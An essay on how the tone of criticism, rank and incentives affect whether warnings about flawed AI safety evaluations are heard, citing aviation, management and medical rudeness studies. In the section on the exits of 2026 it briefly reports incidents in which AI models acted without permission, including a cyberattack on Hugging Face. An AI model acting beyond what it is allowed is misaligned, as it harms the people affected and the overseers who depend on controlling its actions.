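Crocker's Rules, which applied in the side room of the invented LessWrong dialogue, are named after Lee Daniel Crocker, a programmer who worked on Wikipedia's early software. Someone who declares Crocker's Rules tells others they can write to inform, without trying to be tactful, and takes responsibility for their own reaction.

An engineer who declares Crocker's rules invites blunt comments on her own work, but gains no right to be blunt about anyone else's. A reviewer could then write to her, "120 crashes scored as passes. Real rate 5%. Redo the conclusion." This spares the reviewer the work of softening the message and the engineer the work of interpreting it.

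Knowing that bluntness is deliberate may also make it hurt less. Davis quotes a 2018 comment to Achmiz in which Jacob Falkovich, another LessWrong author, said he had come to see Achmiz as disagreeable. When Achmiz said that he was disagreeable on purpose, Falkovich's feeling "flipped entirely to become positive". He no longer had to wonder whether the criticism meant that Achmiz hated him or his writing. This is one person's reaction, but it didn't depend on Achmiz changing what he wrote.

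The rules cover only the person who declares them, not others who read the exchange, so blunt review by invitation probably works best in private or in a small group.

### Warnings in the cockpit

The strongest evidence for blunt criticism comes from aviation, because cockpit recorders preserve what crews said before a crash. On 13 January 1982, an Air Florida Boeing 737 took off from Washington with snow and ice on it and crashed into the Potomac River. A paper collected in Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, a report on research for NASA, reproduces parts of the conversation. While the plane waited, the first officer, who was second in command, remarked on the icicles and said that de-icing gave "a false feeling of security". He suggested another check, and the captain replied that they would be leaving in a minute. During the takeoff roll, the first officer said that an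 engine reading wasn't right. The captain disagreed, and the first officer said, "Ah, maybe it is."

The paper gives two reasons why hints like these fail. A listener may take them literally and hear only a remark about icicles, or may understand the hint but mistake politeness for indecision. The first officer did at one point say plainly that the reading was "not right", but then he backed down. A defender of Achmiz would say that the first officer lacked persistence as much as directness.

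Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986) studied mitigated speech in that flight and seven other accidents in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*. They divided the transcripts into 1,725 speech acts, such as requests, reports and acknowledgements, and rated how softly the speaker put each one. "Close the window" is direct, "Would you close the window?" is mitigated, and adding "please" and "would you mind" makes it highly mitigated. The scale also had a level for aggravated speech, such as "Listen, close that damn window right now." Six airline professionals rated a sample of the speech acts and agreed with the researchers about 80% of the time.

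Crew members softened their requests more when speaking to a superior. Among 266 remarks that introduced a new topic, the ones that nobody followed up were softer on average than the rest. Among 62 proposals that needed the captain's approval, the ones he didn't approve were also softer on average. Chance alone would produce differences this large less than 1% of the time.

Crews spoke more directly once they recognised an emergency, but the researchers counted an emergency as starting only when the whole crew was attending to it. The first person to spot the danger has to speak up before then, while everyone is still being polite. A researcher who is alone in doubting an evaluation is in much the same position.

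There are several reasons not to lean too heavily on this study:

- All eight flights ended in accidents, so it can't show how often a soft warning works on an ordinary flight. Other researchers have described mitigation as a feature of crews that rate highly for safety.
- People tend to hedge when they are unsure. Captains may have ignored some of the softer proposals because they were worse proposals.
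- The remarks came from only 25 speakers, and remarks from the same conversation aren't independent, so the result is probably less certain than the statistics suggest.
- Aggravated speech was rare, and the researchers didn't test whether it worked better than direct speech.

The last point matters most for the argument about tone. The study provides some evidence that "close the window" works better than "would you mind closing the window", but no evidence on whether "close that damn window" would have worked better still.

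### How pilots phrase a correction

Later researchers asked pilots directly what they would say. For Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, 157 male pilots from three American airlines read about eight incidents in which the other pilot had made an error, and wrote down their exact words. In one incident, the other pilot keeps flying towards a storm. The requests fell into six types, which translate easily to the invented evaluation with the crashed runs:

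| Type | A pilot's version | An engineer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | "Take the 2% figure out." |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | "I think we need to rescore the crashed runs before this goes out." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | "Let's rescore the crashed runs." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | "How would you like to handle the crashes?" |
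| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | "I think it would be wise to rescore these." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | "120 crashes is a lot." |

Captains mostly gave commands, while first officers mostly hinted. Captains used commands for 47% of their requests when the risk was low and 63% when it was high. First officers' use of "I think we need to" statements rose from 4% to 16% when the risk was high, but they still hinted more than anything else. In *Variation in Crew Communication*, Fischer separately counted 1,569 requests and found a similar gap, with commands making up 36% of captains' requests and 10% of first officers'.

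Rank mattered more than the speaker's sex. When 31 female American pilots did the same task, the captains mostly gave commands and the first officers generally hinted, just as the men had. Nationality made some difference. The gap between captains and first officers was larger among Americans than among Europeans, although earlier surveys of attitudes had suggested that American crews were less hierarchical. Junior staff at a laboratory might therefore still hint at problems instead of stating them directly, even if staff report in a survey that anyone can challenge anyone.

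Fischer and Orasanu then asked 63 other pilots how well each phrasing would work on them if they had made the error. The results count against the view that blunter is always better. Captains rated "I think we need to" statements, preferences and hints from a first officer above commands. First officers also preferred "I think we need to" over commands from a captain. Pilots rated direct phrasings more favourably when the risk was high, but even then both groups rated "I think we need to" above a command. They also rated requests that gave a reason as more effective and no less direct.

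The rating scale partly explains why commands did badly. The top score was for words that suited the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate", and the bottom score was for "tactless, excessive or inappropriate" words. On that scale, a rude sentence that saved the plane could have scored poorly. The pilots were also predicting their own reactions at a desk. In the accident transcripts, where captains were flying, the softer proposals did worse.

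The explanation is also partly that some of these "hints" were quite plain. "Clearance was to 9000!" counted as a hint because the speaker named a problem but no remedy, yet a captain who heard it would know exactly what was wrong. For AI safety, the useful distinction is between criticism that leaves the remedy to the author, which seems harmless and often sensible, and criticism that is vague about the fault.

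Together, the cockpit studies suggest stating the problem, giving the reason and saying what "we" need to do about it, which is blunt without being curt.

The lesson should also apply to AI laboratories, though less strongly. Pilots speak aloud and may have only seconds to respond, while someone reading a comment on a draft can reread it and ask what the writer meant. But a hedged comment in a laboratory may pass through several people before it reaches whoever decides on a release. An engineer's "may be worth checking" could become a footnote in the full report and then disappear from the summary that executives read.

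### Phrases for raising the alarm

Airlines responded to accidents like these by teaching crews to escalate. Early training courses tried to make junior pilots more assertive and captains less authoritarian. One well-known method is PACE, which the former airline captain Robert Besco proposed in the 1990s. Its letters stand for probe, alert, challenge and emergency, and a pilot moves to the next step if the last one gets no adequate response. The engineer with the crashed runs could use the first three steps like this:

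1. Probe: "Why does the script count a crashed run as a pass?"
2. Alert: "Counting crashes as passes makes the model look safer than it is. Over the runs that finished, the rate is 5%, which is above our limit."
3. Challenge: "This report is wrong, and it shouldn't go to Friday's meeting until we've fixed the figure."

At the emergency step, a first officer warns the captain that they will take the controls, and does so if necessary. Most engineers can't do anything similar. The nearest equivalents are a reviewer who can block a release or a formal channel to someone who can. The first three steps may work partly because both pilots know about the fourth, so a laboratory that copied only the phrases would copy the weaker part of the method.

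Hospitals teach a shorter version called CUS, in which the speaker says "I'm concerned", then "I'm uncomfortable", and finally "this is a safety issue". Fixed phrases make it easier for a junior person to speak up, because they don't have to invent a way of contradicting the boss. The phrases also make it harder to take offence, because everyone has learned the same words.

They help only if people save the strongest words for serious faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team receives 100 objections, of which 10 concern serious faults. If people hedge all of them, the hedging tells the reader nothing, and each has a 10% chance of being serious. Now suppose people speak plainly about 8 of the serious faults and 9 of the 90 minor ones. Then

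$$P(\text{serious} \mid \text{plain}) = \frac{8}{8+9} \approx 47\%, \qquad P(\text{serious} \mid \text{hedged}) = \frac{2}{2+81} \approx 2\%$$

A reader with time for only 17 objections can read the plain ones and find 8 of the 10 serious faults. But if everyone is equally blunt about all 100, readers can no longer use tone to tell which ones matter, and the chance that a plain objection is serious goes back to 10%. A real reader would also look at the content. Even so, a critic who follows Davis's advice to point out every error should probably label how serious each one is.

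Teaching people to escalate doesn't guarantee that they will. Before a 2009 crash, a first officer did not press the captain about continuing an approach while they were dealing with a flap problem. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, US accident investigators responded by recommending role-playing or simulator exercises in which first officers practise voicing concerns assertively and captains learn to support them. Another article from the Flight Safety Foundation criticises a widely used safety model for assuming that pilots always speak up and admit mistakes. Research by the article's author found that they don't. This suggests rehearsing escalation phrases with both the people who will say them and those who will hear them.

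### How managers respond to direct suggestions

In *Say It as It Is*, Lam, Lee and Sui (2019) studied how managers respond to employees' suggestions, treating directness and politeness as separate qualities. They found that managers were more willing to endorse a suggestion when the employee made it directly, but this benefit depended on the employee also being polite and credible.

This result strongly favours plain but civil criticism, since both indirectness and rudeness seem to put a speaker at a disadvantage. Credibility also matters, which is less encouraging for junior staff, who have had less time to earn it. A new researcher who copies a senior colleague's three-line dismissal of an evaluation may get a much colder reception, which is one reason to attach the log files and the recalculated rate.

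However, plain wording can't make an unwelcome message welcome. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, found that managers were less likely to endorse ideas that challenged existing practice than ideas that supported it, and rated the people who offered them as worse performers. An objection to a release nearly always challenges existing practice. Endorsement is an imperfect measure of success, though, because a manager can endorse a bad suggestion, or agree with a good one and not act on it.

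### Doubts that nobody can defend yet

Blunt criticism is easiest for people who already know what they want to say. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes a doubt he couldn't turn into a convincing argument. He joined Anthropic in late 2022, when about forty people worked in its office. By November he had decided that its high-level alignment research "just doesn't add up" for him. The company was training assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and he didn't see how that approach would scale.

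He kept this to himself, although he remembers the leadership as "very responsive to criticism". His colleagues were brilliant, and he knew from earlier research that he tended to like his own grand theories too much. In December he still felt the company wasn't doing what mattered. But he writes, "I can't win any of the arguments", and he decided he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence.

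Nobody in this account silenced him with contempt. If his memory is right, a culture in which the best argument wins can also keep people quiet, because they wait until they have an argument that could win. That standard is sensible for a claim in a finished report, but it may be a bad one for an early doubt about strategy, which is usually vague and easy for a more articulate colleague to defeat.

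The memoir is weak evidence for this. Vendrov wrote it more than three years later, mostly from memory, and warns that it is one junior employee's experience, weighted towards emotionally intense moments. He also had other reasons to stay quiet. He was already somewhat burned out when he joined, and in a companion post, *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), he writes that a "fear-greed complex" had paralysed him there. His doubts about the research may also have been wrong, as doubts that lose every argument often are.

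Still, an organisation would want to know about such doubts. Davis most admires Achmiz's willingness to say "No, I don't understand" and to keep saying it until someone gives a satisfactory explanation. Vendrov could have done that without any theory of his own. But Davis also defends readers who ask for an example, don't get one, and conclude that the author probably has no good answer. Under that norm, someone with only a hunch has good reason not to post it.

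One remedy is for critics to be as blunt about their uncertainty as about the faults they see. A researcher could write, "I'm 30% confident that this approach stops working with more capable models, and I can't yet say why." Colleagues wouldn't need to answer that as fully as a worked-out objection, and they could reasonably carry on with the project. But if eight people on a team of twelve reported the same doubt, the team would learn how widely it was shared, which no single argument between two of them would have revealed.

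## The case that power and incentives matter more than tone

A team can learn that eight of its twelve members doubt a project and still carry on. People who think power and incentives matter more than tone expect this to happen often. In their view, the person in charge understood most of the warnings that were ignored, but acting on them would have meant missing a launch date or losing a customer or a budget, however the warnings were worded.

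Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer warns an executive that crashed runs have made a model look safer than it is. Delaying the release would cost the executive 10 points of whatever the executive cares about. Releasing a dangerous model would do 1,000 points of harm, but most of that would fall on other people and only 20 points on the executive. If *q* is the executive's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous, a selfish executive delays when

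$$20q > 10, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > 50\%$$

An executive who bore all the harm would delay whenever *q* exceeded 1%. A better-worded warning might raise *q* from 20% to 35%, but that wouldn't change the selfish executive's decision. Better wording changes the decision only when a warning is already close to the threshold, while changing who bears the harm moves the threshold.

Few executives are this selfish, and a catastrophe would harm those at AI companies along with everyone else. But people are slow to believe a warning that would be expensive to act on, so an executive may sincerely believe that *q* is low.

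This camp is suspicious of complaints about tone for the same reason. If the engineer writes that "an intern would have caught this", the head of evaluations can either rescore the runs or object to the remark about the intern. Objecting takes two minutes, and everyone will agree because the remark was rude. Rescoring takes days and might stop the release. Someone who raises the same fault three times is especially easy to treat as the problem.

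When someone complains about the tone of a criticism, a colleague can test whether the complaint is an excuse by restating the criticism politely. If the polite version also goes unanswered, tone wasn't the obstacle. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Some complaints about tone are sincere, and a manager can object to an insulting criticism and still promptly correct the error it identifies.

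### Fear and futility

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, management researchers at New York University, study "organizational silence", their term for the widespread withholding of concerns within an organisation. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, they write that employees tend to expect that speaking up will get them punished and make no difference. In their account, employees develop these beliefs together, so a newcomer can learn to keep quiet without having had a bad experience.

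In a survey of 845 line managers, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. In separate interviews with working MBA students, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. That is a low threshold, since a single occasion in a career would count. NYU Stern's *Research in the News* describes another study by Milliken and two colleagues, covering 40 employees at knowledge companies. Most had concerns that they hadn't raised with their supervisors, and the third most common reason they gave was that speaking up would be futile.

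Kinder colleagues can reduce fear, but they can't do much about futility. In the earlier model of speaking up, someone who raised a real fault gained *b* and someone who raised a false alarm lost *c*. Now suppose that the speaker gains *b* only if the objection is right and someone acts on it, and otherwise loses *c*. If *p* is the chance that the objection is right and *h* is the chance that managers act on a correct one, speaking up is worthwhile when

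$$p\,h > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

With *b* at 1 and *c* at 0.5, the right-hand side is one-third. If managers act on 60% of correct objections, people speak up once they are about 56% sure. If managers act on only 30%, even someone who is certain stays quiet. Making meetings a little friendlier, so that *c* falls to 0.4, would lead only those who are at least 95% sure to speak up. Cutting *c* to 0.1 would lower that threshold much further, but people who get in the way of a launch rarely face so small a penalty.

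Someone who expects to be ignored can also leave. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, described two responses to an organisation in decline: "exit", which means quitting or buying from a competitor, and "voice", which means pressing for change from within. Anthropic began with an exit. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that its seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology.

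Resigning can get more attention than writing a memo, and threatening to resign can give a memo more force. But the employees most likely to leave over safety are also the most likely to object if they stay. Their departure can even make a company look healthier, because a survey of the remaining staff will find fewer people with unspoken worries.

### The gunner's right answer

The best-known experiment on rank and correct answers is Torrance's (1954) study of US Air Force bomber crews, *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decisions in B-26 Crews*. Crews accepted the correct answer 94% of the time when the pilot knew it, 80% when the navigator did and 63% when the gunner did. They were therefore about six times as likely to miss the right answer when the gunner knew it as when the pilot did.

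These percentages come from a later account, Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses*, which mistakenly describes the men as Navy crews, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The order is more certain, because *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1971) also reports that pilots had more influence than navigators, and navigators more than gunners. This was true even when the pilot was wrong, and also on tasks unrelated to flying, such as making up a story about an ambiguous picture.

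Berger and colleagues found the same pattern in juries and hospitals. During ward rounds at one psychiatric hospital, the most passive resident doctor participated more than the most aggressive nurse. They concluded that people working together to find a right answer treat status as a sign of ability unless they have a specific reason not to. A famous researcher's opinion of a scoring script might therefore outweigh a contractor's, even if only the contractor has opened it.

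The bomber experiment doesn't fully separate rank from tone. The gunner's 63% covers cases in which he knew the answer, and some gunners may have mumbled it or kept it to themselves. First officers in the cockpit studies hinted, whereas captains gave commands, and gunners may well have hinted too. Rank could then have affected the results partly by changing how people spoke.

In an experiment by Ethan Burris, described by Nextgov, teams of four students discussed a supply-chain problem. Everyone received facts that favoured one solution, and one member, the critic, also received facts showing that a different solution was better. As in Burris's research on managers, discussed earlier, leaders tended to give lower ratings to people who challenged more. Presenting the critic as an expert made their comments seem more valuable but did not remove the penalty.

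The students had only just read about the supply-chain plan and had little reason to protect it, so a leader who has spent a year on a model might react more strongly to a challenge. But the experimenters counted challenges without varying their tone, and some of the students who objected most may also have been the most irritating.

Rank probably matters less when anyone can check the answer, as with the crashed runs. But someone who suspects that a test doesn't measure deception is asking colleagues to trust their judgement, so their position is much more like the gunner's.

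### Who can afford to criticise whom

Outside the companies, power in AI safety comes largely from funding. Many people in the field have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers, and the movement has only a few large funders. Its members describe different reasons for staying quiet, depending on who would be criticising whom:

| Critic | Target | What holds the critic back |
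|---|---|---|
| Employees | Their managers | They gain little, and a manager who resents the criticism may never admit it |
| Researchers | Funders | The few funders tend to agree with each other, so upsetting one can feel like a lifetime ban |
| Researchers | Other organisations | They are friends with the staff and go to the same conferences |
| Funders and leaders | People they fund or manage | Public criticism looks like bullying, so funders reject an application without explaining why |

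The problem in the last row makes the others worse. Applicants who get no explanation tend to invent one, and some conclude that a funder rejected them because they criticised it. A funder could prevent this by giving reasons, but that takes time and invites arguments.

The critics who speak publicly are often those with the least to lose, and they may know less than the people who stay quiet. A director who gets frank disagreement from close colleagues may wrongly conclude that everyone feels free to disagree, even though those colleagues already share most of the director's views.

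Most of this evidence is anecdotal, and some experiences point the other way. One academic who often criticises the movement has found its members unusually open and is regularly invited to speak at their events. But an academic whose salary comes from outside the movement has less to fear from criticising it than a researcher whose grant is up for renewal.

The movement has also tried paying for criticism through prize contests. These change incentives directly, but only for the winners, whom insiders usually choose. A prize also doesn't oblige anyone to change a decision, so an organisation can welcome criticism and praise it in public without acting on it.

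### What the laboratories promise

Laboratories have tried to protect critics with written policies. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, for staff who would rather not go to a manager, HR, Compliance or Legal. Its Raising Concerns Policy, published in January 2026, bans harassing or retaliating against anyone who uses any of these routes. The policy also recognises their right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. Staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

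OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee-relations and security teams handle reports of possible breaches of the law or company policy, and some issues may go to the board's audit committee. This process is sensible for misconduct but less obviously suited to a researcher who thinks a safety test measures the wrong thing, since nobody has broken a rule and someone has to judge whether the researcher is right.

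Anthropic made similar promises in its May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, which covered the testing and release of dangerous models. Staff could anonymously report possible violations to the officer in charge of the policy. The company also promised to protect them from retaliation and to create a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. It said it would not use non-disparagement agreements that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic replaced this version of the policy in February 2026.

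The organisation SaferAI scored commitments like these in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its scores for speaking up look quite different from its scores for two other parts of governance. One is whether a company has a body that can challenge management, and the other is whether a board committee oversees risk:

| Company | Speak-up culture | Challenge to management | Board risk committee |
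|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 90% | 50% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 75% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| xAI | 75% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 25% | 50% | 90% |

Four of these five companies, all but OpenAI, did better at promising that staff could report a concern than at giving anyone the power to act on it. OpenAI's board could reverse a safety decision, although its leaders could also decide without the internal advisory group. People who think power matters most would give the last two columns more weight than the first.

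These scores all rate written commitments rather than behaviour. SaferAI read only each company's safety framework, and OpenAI scored 25% for speaking up because its framework didn't commit to protecting staff from retaliation, although the separate policy it published in January does. A company can also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to be careful with G42's high scores.

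Whether staff trust these channels is a separate, unanswered question. The Movchan Agency poll found fears of a blacklist and of lost equity, which suggest why a ban on retaliation might not reassure staff. A company that promises not to fire someone still can't guarantee that other employers will hire them.

California's SB 53 gives further protection to certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. SaferAI notes that the law also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. Neither provision helps an employee whose managers listened politely and then released the model.

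### The exits of 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he thought neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

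If he is right, the two companies need different remedies. A clearer or more persuasive warning might sway people who haven't grasped a danger. But people who already believe in the danger, and keep building because they expect a rival to do worse, won't learn much from another memo, whatever its tone.

Former employees of several laboratories had resigned with similar warnings, but this time two senior current Anthropic employees publicly backed much of what Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, said in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also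 wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Marks's remark seems to conflict with the November report in Axios, in which Mills quoted employees who thought executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. Both could be right, since a chief executive might worry more than anyone about extinction in general and still underestimate the problems with one model. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which is a complaint about incentives rather than understanding.

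The companies answered these criticisms in general terms. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson said Anthropic had, for example, delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. That delay is better evidence than the promise, because the company presumably gave something up by delaying.

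Neither spokesperson complained about the critics' tone, so these exchanges don't support the idea that companies use tone as an excuse. But private replies may be different, and a company about to sell shares has good reason to sound gracious.

Coxon kept up his criticism after he left. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful successors. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to start "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

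Employees may have achieved more by speaking up together. In July, over 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that, partly in response to the growing concern, OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. A company can replace one researcher far more easily than several hundred. But the incidents, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, would have put pressure on the companies even without the letter. OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

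### When tone is all a critic has

The best argument against this view is that tone may matter most to people without power. A chief executive who sends a rude message about the crashed runs will get a reply within the hour, but a contractor who sends the same message may be ignored or may not get another contract. The contractor can't change who approves releases, but can choose how to word the objection.

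Some evidence supports the view that power matters more than tone. Lam and colleagues found that directness with managers helped only when the speaker was also polite and credible. *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, a study of pilots, suggests that training junior crew to be more assertive has limited effect on its own and is sometimes counterproductive. A captain may see firm words from an equal as leadership but the same words from someone junior as insubordination.

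This supports the claim that rank affects how people hear a criticism. But it also complicates the view that power matters most, because it means that a junior critic's wording can decide whether anyone listens.

They can reply that an organisation shouldn't depend on its least powerful members phrasing their criticism perfectly. Before approving a report's release, it could require a written answer to any objection that would change the report's conclusion. The contractor would then need to explain the 120 crashed runs clearly, but wouldn't need to be tactful. The rule would work only if someone other than the release manager could decide that an answer was inadequate.

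Such rules still depend on someone recognising that an objection is serious enough to need an answer. A contractor who writes "might be worth a look" may never trigger the rule, and if a contractor insults the release manager, colleagues may be slow to back the objection. A senior colleague can help by checking the logs and raising the point under their own name, but the contractor should read the message before it goes out, in case the colleague has softened "the 2% figure is wrong" to "some questions about scoring".

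## Whether rudeness makes people worse at finding errors

Someone insulted over one error usually still has to look for others. An engineer who reads "an intern would have caught this" might go back and check every line of the scoring script, or spend the afternoon writing a reply. Defenders of harsh criticism tend to expect the first reaction, and advocates of civility expect the second.

Surveys can't establish whether rudeness makes people worse at finding errors. SFU's *Workplace aggression* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 471 studies, covering nearly 150,000 employees, that linked aggression at work to poorer performance. But managers may shout most at people who were already performing badly, and *Kindness Isn't Just about Being Nice*, a 2023 review of incivility in healthcare, suggests that stress may cause both the rudeness and the errors. Experiments provide better evidence because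 researchers choose at random who hears the insult.

### Insults in a simulated emergency

The best-known of these is *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance*, by Riskin, Erez and colleagues (2015). They put 24 teams of one doctor and two nurses, from four Israeli hospitals, through a simulation with a mannequin of a premature baby. The teams thought a visiting American expert was watching by webcam. Before they started, half the teams heard him say he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel". Ten minutes in, he added that staff like those he had seen "wouldn't last a week" in his department. The other teams heard neutral remarks.

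The baby had a severe bowel disease, then got worse because a leaking line had let fluid build up around its heart. Three judges, who didn't know which teams had heard the insults, watched the recordings and rated each person from 1 to 5. The average diagnosis score was 3.18 in the polite condition and 2.65 in the rude one. For procedures such as resuscitation, the scores were 3.26 and 2.77. Both gaps are about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a couple of remarks from a stranger.

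The biggest gap was in diagnosing the fluid around the heart, where the scores were 3.18 and 2.15. The judges also agreed most on this item. Diagnosing the fluid is the part of the simulation most like finding an error, since the treatment had caused the problem. The insults made almost no difference to whether people suspected an infection.

The paper's discussion section overstates the effect of rudeness. It attributes 52% of the variation in diagnosis and 43% in procedures to rudeness, but in the results section, rudeness alone explains 10% and 11%. The larger figures come from a model that also includes how well people shared information and asked for help, so they include much of the ordinary difference between good and bad teamwork.

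The comparison of averages also treats 72 people as independent when they worked in threes. If the scores of teammates correlated at 0.5 (an invented figure), the test statistic for diagnosis would shrink to

$$\frac{2.8}{\sqrt{1 + (3-1)\times 0.5}} \approx 2.0$$

With 24 teams, a conventional two-sided test requires a t-statistic of about 2.1 for significance. The effect is probably real, especially since a separate analysis that did account for teams gave a result in the same direction, but its size is very uncertain.

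*Rudeness and Medical Team Performance* (Riskin et al., 2017) reports a follow-up with 39 teams, in which an actress played the baby's mother. Her remark began "I knew we should have gone to a better hospital" (JournalFeed, *Rudeness Impacts Team Performance*, 2017). According to the World Economic Forum (2017), teams that heard such remarks did worse than the controls on all 11 measures, and kept doing worse through five scenarios over the day. Some teams had first done a computer exercise meant to make them slower to see hostility in others, which protected them from most of the effect. Writing about the experience afterwards didn't help. The exercise's effect fits the idea behind Crocker's Rules that how people interpret a rude remark affects how much harm it does.

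Katz and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with 76 trainee anaesthetists at three American centres. The patient was bleeding internally, and the surgeon was either polite or impatient and rude, although the actors had instructions not to scream or swear. *Kindness Isn't Just about Being Nice* reports that 91% of the trainees with the polite surgeon passed, against 64% of those with the rude one. Trainees failed largely because they did not recognise the bleeding. The raters could presumably hear the surgeon's behaviour, which may have influenced their marks.

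About 65% of the trainees with the rude surgeon thought the surgeon's behaviour had hurt their performance, yet they rated that performance about as highly as the other group did. A reviewer who says a hostile thread "was unpleasant, but the review is fine" could therefore be wrong about the review.

*Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing*, a 2025 review, describes a smaller trial by Johnson and colleagues in which 58 nurses in small teams met either a rude or a neutral actor before a resuscitation exercise. The two groups scored about the same on resuscitation, teamwork and a cognitive test. But 66% of the teams that met the rude actor gave two electric shocks in breach of the protocol, and none of the other teams did. The trial had only about twenty teams, and they could have made many different errors, so a large difference on one error is weak evidence that rudeness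 made them perform worse.

### Sticking with the first diagnosis

*Trapped by a First Hypothesis* (Cooper, Giordano and colleagues, 2022) found in four experiments that rudeness worsens anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one receives. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Outsized Impacts of Rudeness in the Workplace* (2021) describes the experiment with anaesthesia trainees. Half of them watched a senior doctor come in and yell at their instructor for missing a meeting. The simulation then included a hint that the patient might be allergic to one of his medicines. When he deteriorated from internal bleeding, the trainees who had seen the yelling were more likely to misdiagnose allergic shock and treat him for it.

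Nobody had been rude to the trainees. The researchers traced the effect to agitation, meaning feelings such as irritability and distress, and found the same pattern in a general judgement task and a negotiation. Two simple exercises reduced the effect. People either imagined the problem from somebody else's point of view or stopped to think about what information they needed.

The conclusion of a draft safety report always acts as an anchor for its reviewers. A reviewer of the invented evaluation starts from "2%, under the limit" and has to be willing to drop it. If the anchoring result carries over, a reviewer who has just watched two colleagues berate each other is more likely to explain away the 120 crashed runs after noticing them.

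Avesar, Erez and colleagues came closest to testing error correction itself in *The effects of rudeness, experience, and perspective-taking on challenging premature closure*. In 41 simulations at a children's intensive care unit, a doctor took over a wrongly diagnosed patient from a colleague who was either neutral or rude. After a neutral handover, 71% of doctors challenged the diagnosis, compared with 55% after a rude one. In such a small study, chance could easily produce that gap (p = 0.28).

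Experience mattered much more. Only 31% of residents, the most junior doctors, challenged the diagnosis, compared with 86% of fellows and 82% of attending physicians. According to the published percentages, four of eight residents spoke up after a neutral handover and one of eight after a rude one. Among the more senior doctors, eleven of thirteen spoke up after a neutral handover and ten of twelve after a rude one, which is practically no difference. Eight residents per group is far too few to rely on. But if the pattern is real, senior researchers may be right that harsh comments never harmed their own work, but wrong to assume the same of the junior colleagues who write the scoring scripts.

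### How an insult might hide a fault

The simplest explanation is distraction. In Butcher's *Rudeness Doesn't Motivate Workers*, Peter Bamberger, who worked on several of these experiments, compares working after an insult to texting while driving. People have limited working memory, so someone rehearsing a comeback has less of it for the patient. Most of the experiments infer this from performance. A registered trial, *The impact of trainer behaviour on trainee cognitive load and performance*, tests it more directly by recording heart rate, skin response and brain activity while trainees perform simulated surgery.

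Rudeness may also change how colleagues treat each other. In the 2015 experiment, people who had heard the insults shared less information and seemed less comfortable asking teammates for help. Riskin and colleagues found that reduced sharing partly explained the worse diagnosis, and that reduced help-seeking partly explained the worse procedures. That makes sense, since diagnosis depends on combining facts and procedures often need a second person. But the same judges rated the sharing, the help-seeking and the results from the same recordings, so a good overall impression of a team may have raised all of its ratings.

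Gale, Erez and colleagues (2024) proposed a reason for the drop in sharing in *Rudeness and team performance*. Across a series of studies, people exposed to rudeness became more concerned with their own interests and less with the group's, and then shared less. In one study, described in UF Health's *Workplace rudeness can be deadly*, 40 teams built bridges from newspaper and tape, where lighter was better. Teams that heard rude comments built bridges that were more than 50% heavier on average. The medical study in the series, with 24 teams and a simulated infant, resembles the 2015 experiment so closely that its data may not be new.

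Less sharing is particularly bad for a hidden profile, such as the crashed runs when no single engineer knows the whole story. The engineers could all be thinking clearly and still miss the fault because one of them didn't mention a small detail to a colleague they no longer wanted to help.

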